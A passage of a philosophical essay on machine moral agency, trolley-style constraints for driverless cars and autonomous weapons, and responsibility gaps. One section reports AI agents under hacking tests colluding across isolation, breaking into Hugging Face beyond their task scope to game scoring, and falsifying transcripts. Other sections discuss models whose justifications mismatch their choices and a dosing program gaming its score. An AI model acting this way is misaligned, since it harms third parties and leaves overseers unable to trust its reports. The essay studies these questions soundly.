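Keshet supports that claim partly with Searle's Chinese room and partly with a description of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of existing text without generating any of its own. That description is accurate for the first stage of training, but it omits the reinforcement learning that developers now commonly add, in which the model generates answers and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring ones. This later stage doesn't show that the model means what it writes.

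Arguing from mechanism is also difficult in general, because a description of a system's parts can leave out what the whole system does. Someone who looked inside Menace, a matchbox machine that learns to play noughts and crosses, would see only beads. A full account of a nurse's neurons might likewise not mention her reasons, though she had them. Keshet replies to arguments of this kind that the right organisation isn't enough unless the states have meaning for the system itself. Semler thinks that leading theories of belief require only suitable representations, behaviour or causal relations. They disagree about whether states must have meaning for the system, but agree that existing language models are not moral agents.

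### Robots that reliably follow the rules

Gogoshin takes a position between these two sides, holding that moral agency comes in degrees. The highest degree is moral autonomy, which means doing the right thing because one sees for oneself that it is right. Gogoshin considers this neither a realistic nor a desirable goal for robot design. Responsibility begins at a lower degree, with reliable behaviour, so Gogoshin would accept a robot that reliably follows rules as responsible.

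This requirement is stricter than that of Floridi and Sanders, who count any adaptive agent that can cause good or evil as a moral agent. But Gogoshin argues that it matches what people require of one another. We seldom ask people why they did the right thing, and we often praise someone who helped only to impress onlookers. When people do explain themselves, they tend to make up the reasons afterwards. In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, the philosopher Fabio Tollon (2019) shares Coeckelbergh's objection to requiring mental states that nobody can prove another being has.

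Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsibility, although other people treat them as responsible. An awkward consequence is that a nurse who had murdered patients for twenty years might be less responsible than one who had done it once.

Semler and Gogoshin disagree about whether a responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons, or whether being able to act in line with them is enough. The difference can show in behaviour, because changing the circumstances can provide evidence of people's reasons. For example, a man who helps his neighbour only to impress others will probably stop when no one else is watching.

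### What tests of recent models show

Researchers who test language models make a similar distinction. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) contrasts moral performance (producing acceptable answers) with moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). It credits the distinction to work by Haas and colleagues, who warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable underlying commitments.

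Models often do well on tests of moral reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared them with people who were not experts in ethics, using the kind of short moral stories common in earlier research, and the models generally did better on several dimensions. But the paper concludes that these tests may substantially overestimate the models, because the stories usually make clear which facts are morally relevant, so the models do not have to pick them out from other information. It also criticises existing tests for not properly checking whether a model can recognise when it needs more information. Both skills would matter on a hospital ward, where the crucial fact may be one line in forty pages of notes, or missing altogether.

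*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that reports of poor moral reasoning in models have overstated their evidence. In its reanalysis of an earlier evaluation, leading models wrote marking guides for moral analyses of various cases. Their guides included 83–89% of the considerations in guides written by people. This is good evidence that models can identify moral considerations, which is the first part of responsiveness, but it doesn't show that those considerations would change what a model did.

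*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) provides evidence of a gap between the two. It gave moral dilemmas to 13 models and classified their explanations by stage of moral development. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the fifth and sixth stages, the highest on its scale, which involve appeals to general principles. They did so whatever their size or design and however the researchers prompted them. This roughly reverses the pattern among humans. In some models, the justification did not match the action chosen. Such a model might appeal to a patient's dignity and then pick the option that ignored it. It would do well on Hills's test of explaining a verdict in one's own words, but its explanation would not guide its choice.

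*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence in a strong sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and notes that a single model can produce arguments from several incompatible moral standpoints. The first conclusion depends partly on how its terms are defined. Véliz would say that nothing without feelings could have concern for others, however well it did on tests, while Semler would ask whether the model's apparent concern affected its behavior.

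### Recorded reasons and operative reasons

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were in contact, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

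The recorded reasoning shows agents joining the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their assigned tasks. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks that an unintended flaw in the test made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing mark anyway. That purpose does not require ill will towards Hugging Face. In this respect the agents resemble the dosing program, whose score did not take patients into account.

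At least one agent refused to take part at all and described the activity as malicious in its reasoning, according to a passage quoted in a forum discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. The agent may have been responding to a moral reason, or it may have refused by chance. Researchers could find out more by running the same agent many times from the same point, with and without the evidence of malice.

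An agent can recognise that an action is outside its permitted scope without recognising it as wrong. A nurse who orders a scan without authority may know that she is breaking a rule and see nothing immoral in it. The records therefore show that agents could represent a limit and cross it anyway, but not that they generally judged the attack to be wrong.

The records are also imperfect evidence. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse them, though it calls these tools often unreliable. It also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

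Even a complete and unaltered record might not show why an agent acted. A model's written reasoning is also generated text, and a good explanation can accompany an action that has some other cause. The ward assistant wrote that the man was distressed, but it might have given him the same dose if he had been calm. To find out, the hospital could remove every sign of distress from 100 similar records. Suppose the assistant lowers the dose in only 4 of them. The hospital then restores the original records and tells the assistant that alarms no longer affect its score, and it lowers the dose in 90. That would be strong evidence that the assistant was mainly responding to the alarms.

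*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes a related test using pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer conflicts with the correct action. Both test for what Semler calls regulative control, which includes acting differently if the reasons had been different, and neither requires knowing whether the model feels anything.

### Stopping a system by giving it a reason

Suppose a nurse is about to give a man a very large dose because she thinks he is dying and in agony. A colleague tells her that she has the wrong patient and that this man is recovering from a knee operation, so she puts the syringe down. Véliz says that people cannot persuade an algorithm in this way and can only programme it.

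This is too strong as a description of how language models behave. If the colleague typed the same sentence to the ward assistant, it might well cancel the dose. Véliz could say that the sentence was only another input, but the hospital would care more about how widely the effect held. The assistant might stop even for a reason nobody had foreseen, and even when stopping lowered its score, in which case anyone on the ward with a good reason could prevent a death. Or it might stop only for warnings like those in its training, and then someone would need to anticipate the danger, and the hospital would have to restrict the assistant or have it retrained.

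*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons is highly unreliable, especially in new or ambiguous situations. For example, two assistants might each correctly withhold sedatives in 1,000 test cases, one because the patients might stop breathing and the other because it has learned that such patients' records carry a red flag. On a ward where nobody uses the flags, only the first will keep withholding the drug, so the second is much more likely to kill a patient despite having the same test score.

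Evidence of moral understanding could help a hospital estimate an AI system's propensities, because the system's reasons help predict what it will do in untested cases.

Moral agency does not guarantee good conduct. A nurse who murders her patient may understand perfectly well why she shouldn't. A system that responds to reasons also responds to false ones, so a visitor who lied about a patient's wishes might talk the AI assistant into giving a dose that a simple limit in the pump would have blocked. In an emergency, it may be better to have a machine that stops whenever anyone presses a button, with or without a good reason. A sensible hospital would keep the dose limit and the stop button even if the assistant passed every test.

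For these purposes, it would not matter whether the assistant was conscious or whether engineers had chosen all its values. If it reliably changed its behaviour when someone gave it a good reason, it would be as easy to stop as a person who did the same. But its consciousness and the origin of its values might still affect whether the man's family could properly blame it for his death.

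## Whether moral limits on killing apply to a machine that is not an agent

Most of the philosophers discussed so far believe that existing machines are not moral agents. People still have to decide what to build such machines to do when they could save several lives by taking one. Most people think there are limits on when a human may do that. Philosophers disagree about whether the same limits apply to machines, and they have drawn opposite conclusions from the premise that a machine is not an agent.

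### Killing one person to save five

A moral constraint is a rule that forbids an act, such as killing one person, even when the act would prevent more deaths. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a man on a footbridge above the track is heavy enough to stop it if someone pushes him off. Pushing him would mean one death instead of five, yet most people think it would be wrong. Deontologists typically accept such constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes them as the opponents of consequentialists, who judge choices by their outcomes.

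Some ways of killing one person to save five do not seem to break a constraint. Many people who would refuse to push the man would pull a lever to turn the trolley onto a side track where one person is standing. A common explanation is that pushing the man uses him as a means of stopping the trolley, while the person on the side track dies as a side effect of saving the five.

The distinction matters for driverless cars. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and it can spare them only by swerving into one person on the pavement. This resembles the side track, so many people would let a human driver swerve. To test whether constraints apply to machines, we also need a case like the footbridge. Suppose a runaway lorry is about to hit five people but will stop if it hits someone first. A driverless car could save the five by ramming a cyclist into the lorry's path. Few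 people would let a human driver do that.

### From no agency to no constraints

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017) that moral constraints do not apply to robots. They think robots have no conscious experience and so lack the mental capacities for moral agency. Constraints only forbid agents from doing things, so they cannot apply to something that isn't an agent. A robot's behaviour can then be judged only by its outcomes. According to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book that contains their chapter, they conclude that robot ethics ought to be consequentialist.

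A human driver who rammed the cyclist would break a moral constraint on killing, however many people she saved. If the car rams him by itself, nobody at the scene has broken that constraint. On this argument, the car should ram him because one person dies instead of five. The argument also implies that the car should swerve in the other case, even if a human driver ought to stay on course.

It is unclear what "should" means when applied to a machine that is not an agent. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, agree that existing autonomous systems are not moral agents, but consider it misleading at best to ask what such a system ought to do. They discuss Judith Jarvis Thomson's suggestion that a toaster ought to toast bread, because one that doesn't is defective. In that sense, a military robot ought to fire when it receives a valid order, even if the target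 is an innocent civilian.

The claim that the car should ram the cyclist may mean only that the outcome would be better if it did. The outcome would be just as good if the wind blew him in front of the lorry, but that wouldn't give anyone permission to push him.

The main reply to the argument is that constraints still apply to the people who design and use the machine. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves largely accept this. They deny that the lack of constraints on robots permits human beings, who are moral agents, to create robots that behave like consequentialists. An engineer who programs the car to ram cyclists whenever this would save more people has decided that those cyclists will die. She can't defend herself by saying that the car has no duties, just as a man who sets a spring-gun can't defend himself by saying that the gun has none.

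Talbot and his co-authors think that uncertainty can sometimes make it permissible to build such a machine. According to Francis and Karhu, they suggest that the constraint against imposing a possible harm may weaken faster than the harm's probability falls, while the reason to provide a benefit weakens only in proportion to the benefit's probability. For example, it might be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death on one person for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches.

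To use invented figures for the ramming car, suppose the constraint against killing the cyclist counts for as much as ten lives. Ramming him would save only four more people than it killed, so it would be wrong. Now suppose a particular car has only a 0.01% chance of meeting such a situation. The expected benefit of programming it to ram is 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004 lives. If the constraint weakened in proportion to the probability, it would count for 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 lives, and the program would still be wrong. If it weakened with the square of the probability, it would count for 10 × 0.0001² = 0.0000001 lives, and the program would be permissible.

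Francis and Karhu doubt that reasons against harming work so differently from reasons to help. They also point out that a company programs many cars at once. If each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting the situation and the company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none of them meets it is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.0045%. The company should expect about ten rammings, so it can't treat each one as too unlikely to matter. An engineer who considers one car at a time makes the same mistake as a polluter who considers only the harm from a single litre.

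### Whether setting a policy is the same act as killing someone

Francis and Karhu offer a better argument for treating programming differently. They argue that an engineer who programs a car to swerve gives it a disposition, and that the morality of creating a disposition can differ from the morality of acting on it. The car may never meet the situation in which it would swerve, or may meet it several times. They reject the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which says that people may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it in that situation.

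One difference is that people may know in advance how a machine is programmed. Francis and Karhu imagine police robots that respond to any hostage-taking by killing everyone involved, including the hostages. If every would-be kidnapper knew this, there might be no more kidnappings, so it might be permissible to program the robots that way. It would still seem wrong for a police officer to order such an attack once a kidnapper had taken hostages. Publicity might have worse effects with cars. If everyone knew that cars swerved away from groups, a group of teenagers could step into the road for fun and send a car towards someone walking alone.

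The other difference is that the programmer usually doesn't know who will die. Francis and Karhu imagine three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, with a disease that will soon take one of three equally likely forms. Each form is harmless to one patient but kills the other two. A drug would cure those two but kill the patient who would have survived. A medical robot must give the drug either to all three patients or to none.

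Suppose a doctor waits until she knows which form of the disease a patient has. Giving the drug would then mean killing a particular patient who would otherwise have been fine, and most people would balk at that. But if she must irreversibly program the robot before the disease develops, programming it to give the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three.

To show that this is permissible, Francis and Karhu divide the drug into three separate drugs, each of which affects only one patient. As long as nobody knows which form the disease has taken, the doctor should surely give Ali his drug. A surgeon would likewise operate on an unconscious man whose cancer was twice as likely to kill him as the operation was. The same reasoning applies to Bianca and Annabelle. Giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the original one, so if it is permissible to give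 each of them, it is hard to see why it isn't permissible to give the original.

This argument is convincing for the medical robot but harder to extend to the swerving car. If each of the six people were equally likely to be the one standing alone, each would have a five in six chance of death if the car stayed on course and a one in six chance if it swerved. But on real streets, a postman who works alone on the pavement would be the one standing alone more often than a schoolchild who walks in a crowd. Unless the cars also made him safer overall, he could object that the policy protected other people by putting him at greater risk.

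A policy can be abhorrent even if it is in everyone's interest beforehand. Francis and Karhu discuss programming a machine to kill healthy people when their organs would save several others. Under certain conditions, this would improve everyone's chances of a long life, but most people would still reject it. Francis and Karhu claim only that being in everyone's interest beforehand gives a policy some justification, not that it always makes the policy permissible.

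Johann Frick proposes a stricter rule that each stage of a policy must be justifiable to every person at the time it happens, even if a machine carries it out. In his example, a doctor can start an automatic process that selects ten of a hundred paralysed children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments, and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Every child might prefer a 90% chance of a cure to certain paralysis, but Frick thinks nobody could justify the experiments to the ten children the lottery selects.

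Francis and Karhu reply that when a machine kills someone by itself, nobody is acting at that moment, so people have to justify their earlier decision to start the process rather than the killing itself. They then change the example so that a button kills ten children at random, and doctors experiment on the bodies afterwards. None of the children object to this use of their bodies, so the later stage is easy to justify, yet pressing the button seems as bad as starting the original process. They conclude that if both are wrong, the reason must be that killing children in order to use their bodies is especially wrong.

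This answers Frick, but it also limits what a policy can permit. If killing people to use their bodies is especially wrong, a doctor can break that constraint by pressing a button before anyone knows whom it will kill. The case of the medical robot is different because the patient who dies is not a means of curing the others, and each patient's risk comes from a drug that was also their own best hope of surviving. The case of the ramming car is much closer to that of the button, since the car's designers would be arranging to use a cyclist's body as a brake.

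Programming a machine to do what a person at the scene should not do raises a further problem. Suppose the medical robot is about to give the drug, and a nurse sees that Ali would live without it. If she may unplug the robot, it seems pointless to have programmed it, but if she may not, she has to stand by while it kills him. Francis and Karhu offer two replies. The first restricts their claim to cases in which nobody can interfere. The second compares the program to a fair lottery for dividing resources, whose result people should respect even if they would have divided the resources equally without it.

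The lottery comparison is plausible if the nurse learns only which patient has been unlucky. But a surprising dose might also be caused by a fault, so it would be dangerous for her to treat every such dose as the result of a fair lottery. A hospital that made the robot impossible to stop would therefore lose a safeguard to protect a policy it might hardly ever need.

### What the victim can claim

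The philosopher Linda Eggert asks what happens to people's rights in "autonomised harming", her term for cases where an algorithm decides whom to harm. On the usual view, a person's right not to be killed corresponds to other people's duty not to kill him, and they violate the right by breaching the duty. A driverless car has no duties, so if it kills a cyclist, it is hard to explain how the car could have violated his right.

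Eggert considers three possible solutions. One is to treat the death as bad luck, like being struck by lightning. She rejects this because someone with a right not to be harmed should have a stronger claim to compensation than the victim of a landslide. Another is to treat the car as Thomson treated the falling man, but this faces much the same objection that Otsuka made to Thomson.

The third is to make the machine act as if it had duties, perhaps by giving it a moral rulebook to follow. Eggert thinks this leaves out what she calls moral receptiveness, which resembles Semler's responsiveness to moral reasons but also includes wanting to get the decision right. Although this may justify denying that the machine does its duty, it's a poor reason to withhold the rulebook, because the cyclist would benefit from a rule against ramming people whether or not the car understood it.

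The simplest answer is that the designers or users violated the cyclist's right. Eggert accepts that this will often be true, but thinks some systems may act so independently that nobody can trace the harm to a human breach of duty. Such untraceable harm is much more likely with a program that finds an unexpected method, like the dosing program, than with a car whose designers chose its rule for such cases.

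Eggert also raises a puzzle that she calls perverting permissibility. If pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong partly because of what it reveals about the character of the person who pushes him, that part of the wrong would disappear when a robot does it, because a robot has no character to reveal. An act that no human may perform might then become permissible because people had handed it to a machine. Eggert suggests avoiding this by basing the machine's rules on the rights of potential victims, for example with a rule that a weapon must never kill civilians.

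Her suggestion helps, but the puzzle is less serious than it looks, because somebody put the robot on the bridge with instructions to push people. If being willing to use the man as a brake reveals something bad about a person who pushes him, it reveals much the same about a person who builds a machine to push him. So the designer would still be acting wrongly, whether the constraint came from the victim's rights or from the character of the person who kills him.

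Lack of agency can also make the rules for machines stricter than those for people. Eggert points out that a driver doesn't generally have to sacrifice her own life to save five strangers. But a government that regulates cars has to value all its citizens equally, so it might have to forbid cars from favouring their passengers. Terror may excuse a soldier who shoots a civilian, but it can't excuse a weapon, so Eggert thinks the rules for a weapon's use of force should be much stricter.

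### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and Jenkins have also used the premise that machines are not moral agents to argue against autonomous weapons. With B. J. Strawser, they argued in 2015 that deciding whether someone should live or die takes moral judgement, which machines can't exercise. A machine might kill only the people a good soldier would kill, but it would not do so for the right reasons.

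Purves and his co-authors compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who cannot be moved by moral considerations. Such soldiers sometimes get into armies because they are hard to screen out. The co-authors think this is regrettable, and that it would be much worse for a country to adopt a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. In their view, a country that sends autonomous weapons has adopted a policy of that kind.

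Many people would feel uneasy about an army of sociopaths, but part of the unease may come from expecting them to commit atrocities. To isolate the objection about reasons, we have to imagine that they never do, and then the unease is weaker. People also dispute whether machines can respond to reasons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots that make mistakes will need an internal state that prompts them to correct their errors, and calls this state "machine guilt".

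Suppose, though, that machines can't act for moral reasons, and that in a certain campaign soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians while autonomous weapons would wrongly kill four. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say there is a strong reason against letting machines make such decisions, but other reasons can outweigh it, for example if the machines make far fewer mistakes, so they don't claim that the army must use soldiers here. That seems right. The civilians would have very good reason to prefer the machines, and it would be hard to tell the families of the six extra victims that their relatives died so that someone able to act for moral reasons could make the decision to kill.

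Landmines are an even harder test. An ordinary landmine explodes under anyone who steps on it, while a more advanced one might recognise children and let them pass. Purves and his co-authors accept that their objection applies only to the advanced mine, because only that mine chooses whom to kill, but they think its ability to spare civilians would be a moral improvement. If someone had to use one of these mines, it would be perverse to pick the one that kills children just because it doesn't choose its victims.

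Eggert defends a related duty to entrust moral judgements only to agents capable of wanting to do right. She argues that we would not appoint psychopaths as criminal judges, although we don't mind machines sorting the recycling. But she also thinks it would be "fetishistic" to prefer a world with more harm merely so that the harms could be wrongs for which someone must make amends. Like Purves and his co-authors, she offers a reason against delegation that might be outweighed if delegation led to fewer deaths.

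Zárdai (2023) reaches a stricter conclusion in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*. He argues that machines without human-like capacities can't make moral judgements as we do, so they should not kill without a human operator's involvement. Machines with those capacities could be responsible for what they did, but he thinks it would be cruel to create them only to send them out to kill and be killed. The argument about cruelty doesn't apply to machines that lack those capacities, so the case against them still depends on how much weight we give to human judgement when machines make fewer mistakes.

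The objection about reasons has less force against driverless cars, because they are not designed to kill people and could save lives mostly by avoiding ordinary mistakes. Suppose they prevented 10,000 deaths a year but faced the swerving case ten times. A country that didn't want machines choosing between people could require the cars to brake without leaving their lane. If they then killed five people each time instead of one, forty more people would die each year, but the cars would still prevent 9,960 deaths. So someone can object to letting cars choose their victims without objecting to driverless cars in general.

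### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, argued that autonomous weapons would violate the dignity of the people they killed. He reasoned that a machine can't understand the value of a life, and its target can't appeal to anyone for mercy. In his view, such a weapon treats its targets as objects even when it chooses them accurately. Asaro similarly argues that a human must consider any decision to take a life, and that armies must not leave it to an automatic process.

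These arguments explain why a perfectly accurate weapon might still trouble people, but they also seem to apply to much ordinary killing in war. A gunner who fires at a map reference may know nothing about the people there, and they can't plead with him. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser note that bombing often gives nobody a chance to surrender. If killing people without considering them individually violates their dignity, then artillery violates it too.

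Heyns or Asaro could answer that the gunner at least decided to fire at that place at that moment. But a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon also chooses a place and a time. The difference is one of degree and depends on how much can change between the commander's decision and the killing. A weapon that searches one bunker for a minute differs little from a shell, but if it searches a city for a month, the commander has decided almost nothing about any particular person who dies.

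Dignity arguments are therefore most persuasive against weapons that search a wide area for targets over a long time, and against those that select people by crude signs such as age and sex. They are weaker if the alternative is a frightened soldier who will shoot more of the wrong people, because a civilian whom the soldier mistakes for an enemy may receive no more respect than one whom a machine misclassifies.

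### What people owe to those a machine might kill

The argument that robots should ignore moral constraints on killing and the argument against autonomous weapons both rely on the machine's lack of agency. According to the first, the constraints do not apply when a machine kills, because they bind only agents. The second opposes autonomous weapons on the grounds that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons against killing. Purves and Jenkins can consistently accept both, because the first is about how to judge a machine's behaviour and the second is about which decisions people may hand over to it.

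Both arguments need a further premise about what people owe to those a machine might kill before they can support a conclusion about what people may build. If people owe potential victims only the lowest risk of death, fairly shared, then the machine's lack of a conscience doesn't matter, and people may build whatever kills the fewest. But if they also owe every potential victim a decision by someone who can understand why killing him would be wrong, then the machine's lack of agency is a reason not to let it decide, however accurate it is.

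The first premise is too weak, because it would allow a machine that killed healthy people for their organs as long as it lowered everyone's risk. The second is plausible as one consideration among others, but as an absolute rule it would require humans to do the killing even if more people died as a result. A better premise is that people must not use a machine to treat someone as a means in a way that would be wrong if they did it themselves, and that they should otherwise give great weight to reducing deaths. This would forbid the ramming car but allow the swerving car if the risks were fairly shared, and autonomous weapons if they spared enough civilians to outweigh the loss of human judgement.

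This premise gives no reason to condemn the original dosing program, because its developers never decided to trade the man's life for anyone else's. If they wronged him, they did so through carelessness.

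## Whether anyone is to blame when the machine cannot be

If the developers of the dosing program were careless, the man's family can blame them for his death. If everyone involved was careful, there may be no one to blame, even though it seems that someone should be. Some philosophers think machines that learn will make such deaths common, and one of them concludes that armies should not use such machines to kill.

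### How a gap could arise

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer tells the operator what a machine will do, either in a manual or by relying on common knowledge. If the machine causes harm while working as described, the operator is responsible, and if it does something else, the manufacturer is. A man who sets fire to his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, he can blame whoever made it.

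Matthias thinks this arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning in use. He imagines office tower lifts that learn by trial and error where people will be waiting. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lifts had changed their own settings since installation, so it could neither predict nor prevent the delay. The delay wasn't an ordinary defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias adds that people often can't supervise such machines. Some work too fast, and others, such as a program that diagnoses cancer in remote areas, exist because no expert is available.

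His argument can be put in four steps.

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who make and use a machine that learns sometimes lack that control and foresight.
3. The machine is not a fitting target of blame.
4. So sometimes nobody is to blame for the harm such a machine causes.

A person can be to blame for a harm without foreseeing its details, as long as she could have foreseen harm of the same general kind. A drunk driver can't predict whom he will hit, but we still blame him. The developer who chose the alarm score could not have predicted that the program would give this man this dose on this night, but anyone who rewards a program for keeping a hospital ward quiet ought to ask how it might do so. She also controlled the score and the tests, so Matthias's argument wouldn't excuse her. It might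 excuse a developer who had included breathing in the score, tested for oversedation, and still missed a danger that nobody in the field had thought of.

The hospital's managers couldn't inspect the program's workings, but they decided to connect it to the pumps. Whether someone could have foreseen the harm depends partly on how many patients they have data on. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 sedated patients stop breathing under ordinary care, and 5 in 10,000 do so under the program. A hospital that sedates 1,000 patients a year would expect one such case every two years instead of one every five, and its managers might not notice the difference for a decade. A company that supplies a hundred of these hospitals would expect 50 cases a year instead of 20, and should notice within months if it collects the figures. After that, nobody at the company could claim to be unaware of the harm, even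 if they still didn't know why the program was causing it. Lack of foresight is therefore a much better excuse for the first deaths than for later ones.

The nurse on duty had the least say in this. She could have stopped the pump, so she would be to blame if she saw the man struggling to breathe and walked past, but not if she was busy with another patient and nothing had warned her.

So there could be an overdose for which no developer, manager or nurse is to blame, but only if all of them took reasonable care. The program's ability to learn is not enough to clear them of blame.

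### Sparrow's robot war crime

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that no one can be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, and that in any case they can't control or predict its choices. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but the aircraft picks its own targets, so Sparrow thinks that punishing the officer who sent it would mean punishing her for a decision she didn't control. He also argues that no one can punish the aircraft, because it can't suffer.

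Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, an army treats its enemies "like vermin". He also thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because it would be unfair either to their victims or to the officer who took the blame.

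Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but don't fully grasp the morality of what they do. He says nobody is responsible when these children kill civilians. This seems wrong, because most people blame the adults who recruited and armed the children, and they don't excuse a warlord just because he couldn't predict whom a twelve-year-old would shoot. Sparrow could reply that the warlord is to blame for sending children to fight, not for a particular massacre. But sending them was wrong largely because it made massacres likely, so it is hard to see why he should escape blame when one happens.

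Sparrow's argument that it is unfair to blame the officer is stronger if she was careful than if she was reckless. Suppose she chose the aircraft because years of trials had shown that it was much better than human pilots at sparing people who surrender. It would be unfair to call her a war criminal if the aircraft then bombed prisoners. But it would be much less clear that her decision showed contempt for the enemy.

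### Wanting a punishment that nobody deserves

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher points out that victims may want compensation, and may also want someone to suffer for what happened. A society can provide compensation without finding a culprit, for example through an insurance fund. But on the retributive view, people should suffer only as much as they deserve, and Danaher thinks that deserving punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A developer who carelessly skipped one test might be somewhat to blame for the man's death, and her company might owe his family money, but she might not deserve the prison sentence they hope for. So there can be a retribution gap even when somebody is to blame.

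Danaher cites evidence that the wish to punish is deep-seated. People readily see an agent behind events, will pay to punish those who break a group's rules, and tend to base penalties on what offenders deserve even when they claim to care about deterrence.

A strict retributivist can reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this, but his gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and he worries about its effects. People might look for a scapegoat, or lose faith in courts that identify no culprit and take revenge themselves. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

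*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further and challenges the moral authority of retributive feelings. But the man's family can believe in retribution and still accept that it would be wrong to imprison a careful developer, because she did nothing to deserve it. Their anger is a good reason to investigate the death thoroughly, but it isn't evidence of what the investigation will find.

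### Blame for the decision to deploy

Matthias mentions in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point. Many of his critics would treat it as central. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either the harm was blameless or the blame is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. Which of these applies depends on whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable.

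Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, as described in The Gradient's essay on punishing robots, propose that an army may use autonomous weapons if they endanger non-combatants less than an all-human army would, and if the risk is as low as technology allows. Engineers think the same way about bridges. If they properly designed a bridge to survive the worst rain in 500 years, and the worst in 1,000 years destroys it, nobody is to blame.

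Suppose nurses' mistakes with sedatives used to kill eight patients a year in a group of hospitals, and the dosing program now kills three. The program passes the first half of the test but fails the second, because its developers could have made it safer by scoring it on patients' breathing as well as on alarms. They can be at fault for those three deaths even though the wards are safer than before.

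The Gradient's essay objects that the test would also excuse human soldiers. If an army trained a battalion better than any before it and one soldier still committed a war crime, people would want to know whether she deserved blame. This is true because she is a moral agent, so it gives us no reason to look for further blame when a dosing program causes the harm.

Danaher worries instead that each member of the large team behind such a system may have had so little influence that even the team's combined blame doesn't match the gravity of the harm. But blame doesn't have to match the size of a loss. The two careless hospitals were equally to blame, though only one lost a patient. Developers can likewise be only slightly to blame for a grave harm without leaving any blame unassigned.

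People looking for a guilty individual can also overlook the company. Suppose that one team decided to score the program on alarms, another set the range of doses, and a third knew that deeply sedated patients set off few alarms but did not know about the scoring. Each team did its work competently, yet the company had all the information it needed to prevent the death. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that a suitably organised company can itself be responsible, because its policies and decision procedures let it control what it does, pursue aims and understand harm. He excuses most machines because their designers determine the beliefs and desires behind their choices, which he compares to covert manipulation. Companies are designed too, but he thinks this excuse does not apply to them because they have human members.

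Blaming the company would at least identify the right failure, which was that nobody had the job of putting the information together. It might not satisfy the family, though. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people called for individual bankers and chief executives to be punished, not just for their companies to be fined or dissolved.

### Accidents that nobody caused wrongly

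There have long been deaths for which nobody was to blame. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a Mars rover from Earth, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a special gap in responsibility. Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but argues that these need not be a problem.

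Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that Königs's position makes no sense, because a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved is like a calamity that bothers nobody. He may be right about the ordinary meaning of the words, since people usually say "gap" when something ought to be there. But then it is an open question whether a death that is nobody's fault involves a gap. The family's distress doesn't settle this, because they would also be distressed if a rockfall had caused the death.

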